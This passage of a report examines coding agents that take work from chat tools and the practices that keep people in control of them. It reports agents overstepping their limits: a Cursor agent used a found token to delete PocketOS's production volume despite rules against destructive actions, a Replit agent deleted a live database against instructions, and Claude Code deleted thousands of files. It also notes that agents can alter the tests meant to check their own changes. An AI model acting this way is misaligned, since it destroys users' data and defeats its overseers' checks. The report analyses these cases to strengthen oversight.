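A few days later, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found the token and used it to delete the volume. He also concedes that Railway carried out deletion commands from software immediately, although customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the same delay to commands from software (Railway, 2026).

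They disagree about how much protection Railway had offered:

| | Crane, the day after | Railway, after the recovery |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tokens | Every token gave full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data | It also kept disaster backups at another site |
| Main fault | Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design | An agent with a token that was too powerful, and an old route without the 48-hour delay |

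Railway's account of the backups is probably more reliable, since Railway did recover the data. The two accounts of the tokens differ less than they seem to, because an option for narrower tokens is little help to a customer who doesn't know about it.

Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", which it wrote when he asked it to explain itself. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a past action without a reliable record of what led to it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned readers to be skeptical of such details for much the same reason. The command is much firmer evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it.

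Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor had asked anyone to approve the command. The agent had written instructions not to do anything destructive unless the user requested it, but nothing at Railway enforced them. The agent finished before anyone could have read what it was doing.

### The three cases compared

| | Meta | AWS | PocketOS |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| How the request arrived | An engineer gave the agent a colleague's forum question | Engineers let Kiro make changes; nobody has reported a chat request | As a routine task in Cursor |
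| Who had authority | The engineer, over whether to post the answer | The operator, with more access than intended | PocketOS, which had not asked for a deletion |
| What the agent did | Posted wrong advice | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Deleted a storage volume |
| Who could have checked, and when | The engineer before it posted, or the employee who acted on it | A second person, before the change | Someone at an approval prompt, if there was one |
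| Harm | Internal exposure of data for almost two hours | One service down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | About two days without recent bookings |
| What is in dispute | Whether to blame the agent or the employee who trusted it | Whether to blame the agent or its access | How well Railway protected its customers |

The damage in these accounts came from a forum post, a change to a live system and a command to a hosting provider. None of the accounts describes a reviewer approving a bad pull request, so carefully reviewing every pull request might not have prevented any of the damage.

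A chat agent creates the same kind of risk when an administrator connects it to outside tools. The product manager who asks Claude Tag to remove the discount flag may not know that the channel also gives the agent access to a billing database. But the agent's sandbox holds no passwords, so it couldn't find a forgotten token on someone's laptop the way Cursor did at PocketOS. It might still find one saved in the repository.

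The cases also provide little evidence about whether vague requests contributed to the incidents or the agents went wrong despite clear instructions. Crane published the agent's command and its confession, but not the request that started the work, and the accounts of the AWS outage don't quote the request either.

The clearest example of an agent ignoring instructions is from July 2025. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

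### Has any incident begun in chat?

There seems to be no well-documented incident in which someone gave a coding agent a task through Slack, Teams or Discord and the work then caused harm. Meta's forum is the closest thing to a shared channel, since colleagues could read the agent's answer in a thread and act on it. But the engineer had assigned the task outside the forum, and only the answer appeared there.

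Two other cases also don't show what happens when agents take real work from workplace chat. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* took orders on Discord, but from researchers who were trying to make them fail. In OpenAI's case of conflicting instructions, the model should have posted its results to Slack, but its task didn't come from there.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that chat is safe. All three main incidents happened before Claude Tag launched in June 2026, and fewer teams could assign work to an agent from chat then. An incident could also have started with a chat request that nobody reported. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which collected failures that users had reported on GitHub, notes that such reports often leave out the exact prompt, partly for privacy.

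The failures most typical of chat may also be too dull to report. If the discount flag change led to wrong invoices, outsiders would probably never hear that the work began with a vague Slack message.

### What incident reports can and cannot prove

An incident report can prove that something is possible. The PocketOS incident showed that an agent working on a test system can affect the live one. Reports are most convincing when a company admits something that makes it look bad, as Railway did about immediate deletion and Amazon did about its access controls. They are much less useful for determining how often agents fail or whether chat makes failures more likely.

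Even large collections of incidents can't give a failure rate without the number of tasks agents completed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases, which draw on media reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* has 487 records, but some describe attacks that researchers showed were possible and that harmed nobody. The registry labels these separately, so readers can exclude them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The totals differ because each collection has its own sources and rules.

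Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete 1 million tasks from chat and 20 million from code editors, and that the public hears of 10 incidents from chat and 100 from editors. Editors would account for ten times as many reports, but chat would have twice the rate, with 10 reported incidents per million tasks compared with 5.

Even these rates could be misleading. If companies disclose one in ten incidents that begin in chat but only one in forty that begin in an editor, the true rates would be 100 per million for chat and 200 per million for editors, making chat the safer of the two. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which is safer.

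Revert rates are at least calculated from a known number of pull requests, but none of the three incidents would have shown up in them, because none left a faulty pull request to revert.

Whether an incident becomes widely known depends a great deal on luck and on who reports it. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. Around March 2026, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, had reported something similar on the company's support forum, in a post titled *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. It received no replies. The customer said Railway's own agent, asked only to analyse a connection error, had deleted a database and set up an empty one. Nobody has verified the report, and Railway says its agent presents destructive changes for review before making them.

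Sudden, total losses also make better stories than subtle mistakes. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in under two minutes, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). He had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the copies were links to the originals, and the agent followed them while cleaning up.

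This report is unusual because it mentions the work that went well. The developer had given the agent eleven tasks, and the first ten caused no trouble. We can't infer a failure rate of one in eleven from this, because he probably wouldn't have written the report if all eleven had succeeded.

Nearly everyone who describes an incident has a reason to blame someone else. Amazon sells Kiro, so a finding of "user error" suits it better than a finding that the agent was faulty. A commentator at Last Week in AWS accused the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect the tool. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which attributed it to the customer rather than to Railway. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if they look dangerous.

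Secondary sources then repeat these accounts without the doubts. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states as fact that AI-assisted code changes disrupted both Amazon's online store and AWS. Amazon disputes both parts of this claim. Counting such entries as incidents would therefore mean accepting one side of a dispute.

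If an incident begins in Slack, the thread should preserve the request, but outsiders would depend on the company to publish it.

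## Which working practices keep people in control?

The discount flag could just as easily go wrong in a private session between the product manager and an agent. The finance analyst who knows about the old invoices would have no chance to mention them. A shared channel can help people oversee an agent if somebody acts on what they see there.

### What a shared channel adds

*Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026) argues for Slack's own product by contrasting it with prompting an agent in a private tab. In its account, the person prompting disappears for a while, and colleagues find out about the work too late to catch a wrong assumption.

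A channel works better as an addition to a responsible person than as a substitute for one. More people see a request there, but they may not act on it. In the earlier invented example, one named reviewer missed 10% of changes and a group of eight missed 43%. If the named reviewer and the group all look and decide independently, together they miss only 4.3%. But the named reviewer may relax because others are watching. If that reviewer acts on fewer than about 77% of changes, the whole team misses more than the 10% that the reviewer missed alone.

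The claim that colleagues can correct the work early has indirect support. Experiments have found that supplying missing information usually helps most near the start of a task. For SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues also examined real conversations between clients and freelancers. When requirements missing from the first request came up later, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Nobody seems to have measured how often colleagues watching a channel supply such details.

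The discussion also stays attached to the change, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps reviewers find mistakes. The main figure in Slack's launch post is that over 70% of its new code channels open and close within a day. That figure measures speed, and a colleague who is away that day gets no chance to object.

### Seven practices compared

The table lists the practices in the order they come up during a task. The costs are rough guesses for a job the size of the discount flag, because researchers have measured few of them.

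| Practice | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Restate the goal and scope | The agent does the wrong task | Minutes, plus the wait for a reply | Experiments with simulated users |
| Write a definition of done | Nobody can tell whether the work is finished | A minute or two | Vendor's recommendation |
| Move the thread to the team that owns the code | The people who know the code never see the request | Seconds, plus an interruption for that team | Built into Claude Tag, untested |
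| Name one responsible person | Everyone leaves the work to someone else | Perhaps half an hour of that person's time | An experiment on human-written code, which measured speed |
| Limit the agent's access | A mistake reaches other systems | Set-up time, and some tasks the agent can't do | Built into products; benefit unmeasured |
| Keep changes small and reversible | Reviewers lose track, or damage lasts | Extra reviews and some delay | Surveys and indirect evidence |
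| Require review by someone who didn't ask for the work | The requester's mistaken belief goes unchallenged | Hours or days of waiting | Built into GitHub's agent; benefit not isolated |

### Before the agent writes any code

When an agent restates the goal and scope before it starts, people can object before anything has changed. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm both, and 57% of the developers they surveyed wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

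In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing information from bug reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. When a separate model questioned a simulated user before the agent began, the agent succeeded on about 37% of a similar set of incomplete reports. To reach that rate, GPT-5 asked about five questions per report, while a small model trained for the purpose asked three. Extra questions often didn't help or made the results worse.

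People could more easily answer questions about things they could observe. For the flag, the agent might ask whether anyone should still be getting the discount. A real requester may know less than the simulated user, who had the full bug report. The test also used an older agent.

In SWE-Clar, models that understood the client's requirements better also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 across nine models. Stronger models are probably better at both, so this doesn't prove that understanding caused the success.

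A requester who wants Claude Tag to pause after restating the task has to ask it to. They could ask for a diagnosis first, which Anthropic suggests for bugs because asking for the cause as the result keeps the agent from making code changes nobody requested. For the flag, the first result could be a list of everything that reads it.

A definition of done is the condition a task must meet to count as finished. Anthropic recommends choosing it according to who can confirm it. The agent can close the task itself if the condition is that the tests pass, but if someone has to approve a draft, that person closes it. If nobody can check the condition, Anthropic suggests asking a question instead of setting a task.

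The agent also needs access to whatever would prove it has finished, and Anthropic suggests having it attach that proof. The requester can then read a test result instead of the whole session record. This saves time, but the agent may choose unhelpful proof. A passing checkout test, for example, wouldn't show that billing works. A definition of done also protects people only from problems its writer thought of.

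### Getting the task to the right person

Claude Tag's !fork command continues a thread in another channel. According to Anthropic, the agent posts a message there linking to the original thread and leaves a link to the new thread in the old one. Both channels must be public, and both the requester and the agent must be members of the new one.

The agent starts work in the new thread immediately, so the billing team might see the request only after the work has begun. Asking the agent for only a list of dependencies, not code, would give the team time to respond. The requester also has to know that billing is involved to choose the billing team's channel, which is another reason to have the agent search first.

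Even in the right channel, one person has to agree to take on the task, and tagging someone doesn't mean they have agreed. In Meta's experiment, naming a reviewer sped up review, but the experiment didn't show that reviewers caught more bugs.

How closely that person supervises the agent may depend more on their habits than on the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities explained 2%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained. The researchers recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely and which need approval.

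### Keeping a mistake small

In the same survey, 53% of developers said they restricted their agents' access. Anthropic encourages teams to grant broad access because an agent can produce more useful results by combining more sources. Both approaches make sense for the flag. The agent should be able to read the billing repository, or it may never find the nightly job, but it doesn't need permission to change billing data.

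Permissions protect a team better than written instructions. Anthropic makes this distinction for repositories, calling a file of conventions "guidance" and a required check "a gate". An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if it misreads an instruction. But restricting permissions can also block legitimate work, and an administrator has to keep the restrictions up to date.

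Small changes are easier to review, and 55% of the developers in the survey had difficulty with large or multi-file changes. But the flag change is already small, and the danger is in code it doesn't touch.

Making the change reversible would help more. The team could switch the flag off, leave the code in place, and check that night's invoices before sending them. If the amounts were wrong, someone could switch the flag back on. The agent could delete the code a week later in a second pull request. That would add a week and another review, and the deletion could still break a job that depends on the flag. Doing this for every change would also lengthen the review queue, so it makes most sense where mistakes would be serious.

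Of 175 survey answers about what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, 19% mentioned ways to undo mistakes or limit their damage. One respondent wanted it to be difficult for an agent to create "a large, silent failure".

### Review by someone who didn't ask for the work

A second person is less likely to share the requester's mistaken beliefs. Half of the surveyed developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code. GitHub's rule for its own agent and a two-approval requirement for Claude Tag both bring in a second person, as did Amazon's peer review after its outage.

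Independent review can add a long wait. Soualhi and Suleiman measured merge times for agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files, which control how software is tested, packaged and released. Those that nobody else reviewed or commented on took a median of about half an hour. Those that people did examine took a median of 15.6 hours in one dataset and 49.8 in another. People may pay more attention to difficult changes, so review probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

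The case for requiring review is especially strong for deployment files, because a pull request can change the tests meant to check it. If an agent changes the file that defines those tests, a passing result is no longer independent evidence that the code works. Yet 43% of the agents' mixed changes in one dataset, and 56% in the other, merged with no comment or review from another person. In the second dataset, the figure for people's mixed changes was 19%, though each group had only about 80 changes.

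Soualhi and Suleiman recommend path-based limits, which apply to particular folders in a repository. For folders with deployment files, they would require the owners' approval, turn off automatic merging and have at least one person other than the author review each change. They did not test these rules, and their data are from mid-2025. But only 9% to 10% of the agents' merged pull requests touched deployment files, so the rules would not affect most pull requests. With Claude Tag, the requester isn't the author of the pull request, so the rules should also say that the requester can't be the required reviewer.

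A path-based limit could also protect the billing job. If the shop defines all its flags in one file, it could list the billing engineer as that file's owner and require owners to approve changes. Deleting the flag would then need the engineer's approval, even though the agent never touches the billing code. The engineer would also have to approve every other flag change, unless the billing flags were kept in a separate file.

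### Does a code channel focus attention?

Slack Code, which Slack launched on 20 August 2026, gives a larger task its own temporary channel. Someone mentions an agent, which creates the channel and carries over the context of the original conversation. Slack says people can see there which lines of code the agent has changed, comment on a line and stop the agent. The sidebar shows whether the agent is working, needs attention or has finished. After seven days without activity, the channel disappears from the sidebar.

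Unlike an ordinary thread, this lets people inspect code before there is a pull request and see that an agent is stuck without opening the conversation. But the agent sets its own status, so if it wrongly concludes that nothing else uses the flag, it has no reason to ask for attention. The code view wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the billing job hasn't changed.

Colleagues have to join the new channel to follow the work closely. The original message receives updates, but GitHub presents the new channel as a way to avoid adding "noise to the original conversation". Less noise helps people who don't need to know about the task, but it also makes colleagues less likely to notice a problem in passing.

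Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the twelve people in the main channel has a 10% chance of checking the work. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 72%. If only three join the code channel, each would need about a 34% chance of checking to match that. People who chose to join might well be that attentive, but the person who knows about billing may not be among them.

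A code channel probably focuses attention on a long project that several people are already working on. Hernandez (2026), in *Slack Code*, points out that people without access to the development tools can also comment there, which could help someone in finance. For a quick job like the flag, the channel is more likely to be another place to watch. The analyst might skim a thread in a familiar channel but see no reason to join a channel about code. Slack has not published figures on how often people in code channels catch mistakes.

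### Restricting or replacing pull requests

This problem is larger for open-source projects, because strangers can also send them agent-written changes. Of the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, 44 took a position on pull requests. Twelve supported restricting who can submit them, and 11 supported replacing pull requests. Projects had adopted restriction more often than any other response.

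The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for each new contributor. The contributor first describes the proposed change in their own words, without using AI. If a maintainer approves, the contributor can submit pull requests. The project automatically closes pull requests from anyone else. It introduced the system because AI had made it too easy to produce poor contributions that look plausible.

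GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a milder restriction: a project can limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, and can exempt people it trusts. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In that article, a maintainer of AutoGPT says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again", but a testimonial on the vendor's own blog is weak evidence that review improved.

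These rules would do little for the shop, whose agent works for insiders. GitHub's limit also excludes drafts, which Claude Tag usually opens. But a team could set its own limit on how many of the agent's changes may wait for review. If reviewers can properly read six changes a day and the agent produces twelve, the queue grows by six every day. Once the queue reached that limit, people would have to review some of the waiting changes before starting new ones.

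Zed, which makes a code editor, also makes Delta, a tool that lets developers review and merge changes without pull requests. Delta keeps the code and the agent conversation together, and colleagues can comment on a line of code or a step in the agent's plan. The comments stay attached as the code changes, according to Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026). A reviewer can also ask the agent in the same conversation to explain or fix something.

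Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and by 16 September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes there. This shows that a team can work this way, but not that doing so catches more mistakes. Conversations are private until someone shares them, so the billing engineer would still need an invitation. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor, partly so that outside contributors can keep contributing. Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether Delta, or any of the other responses, improves review.

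### The discount request, rewritten

The product manager's original message was roughly "@Claude get rid of the old discount flag by Friday." A version that people could oversee might be:

> @Claude please prepare to remove the student discount flag from the shop's code. Nobody should still be getting this discount.
>
> 1. List everything that reads the flag, and any repositories you couldn't search. Don't change any code yet.
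> 2. Tag the person who maintains each item, and wait for their answers.
> 3. @Tomás from checkout is responsible for this task. Wait for him to accept it and confirm the plan here.
> 4. Open a small draft pull request. Don't merge it.
> 5. This is done when last month's orders produce the same charges with and without the change, and Tomás and one other engineer have approved it.
>
> I'd like this by Friday, but tell us if the checks need longer.

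The opening identifies the flag and shows what the product manager believes about it, so someone can correct that belief if a few customers still get the discount.

The first two numbered lines do the most to prevent the billing mistake. The product manager doesn't need to know the billing job exists, because the agent should find it by searching and bring in the engineer who maintains it. If the agent can't open the billing repository, that appears on the list too, so Tomás knows where to look.

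The third line makes one person responsible for checking the list and following up on missing answers. The last two lines prevent an early merge and give Tomás a result to check. If the agent can't run the comparison of charges, Tomás can arrange it.

These lines are only instructions, and the agent might miss one, so the repository should also require two approvals and restrict who can merge. If the agent then started coding too early, it would waste some work, but its change couldn't reach customers without review.

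The longer message takes a few minutes to write, and the answers may take a day. That would be excessive for a spelling correction, but it is worthwhile for a change that could affect what customers pay, given the 40 hours of corrections in the earlier example. The second engineer can also read the list and see what is missing, instead of just posting a doubtful emoji.
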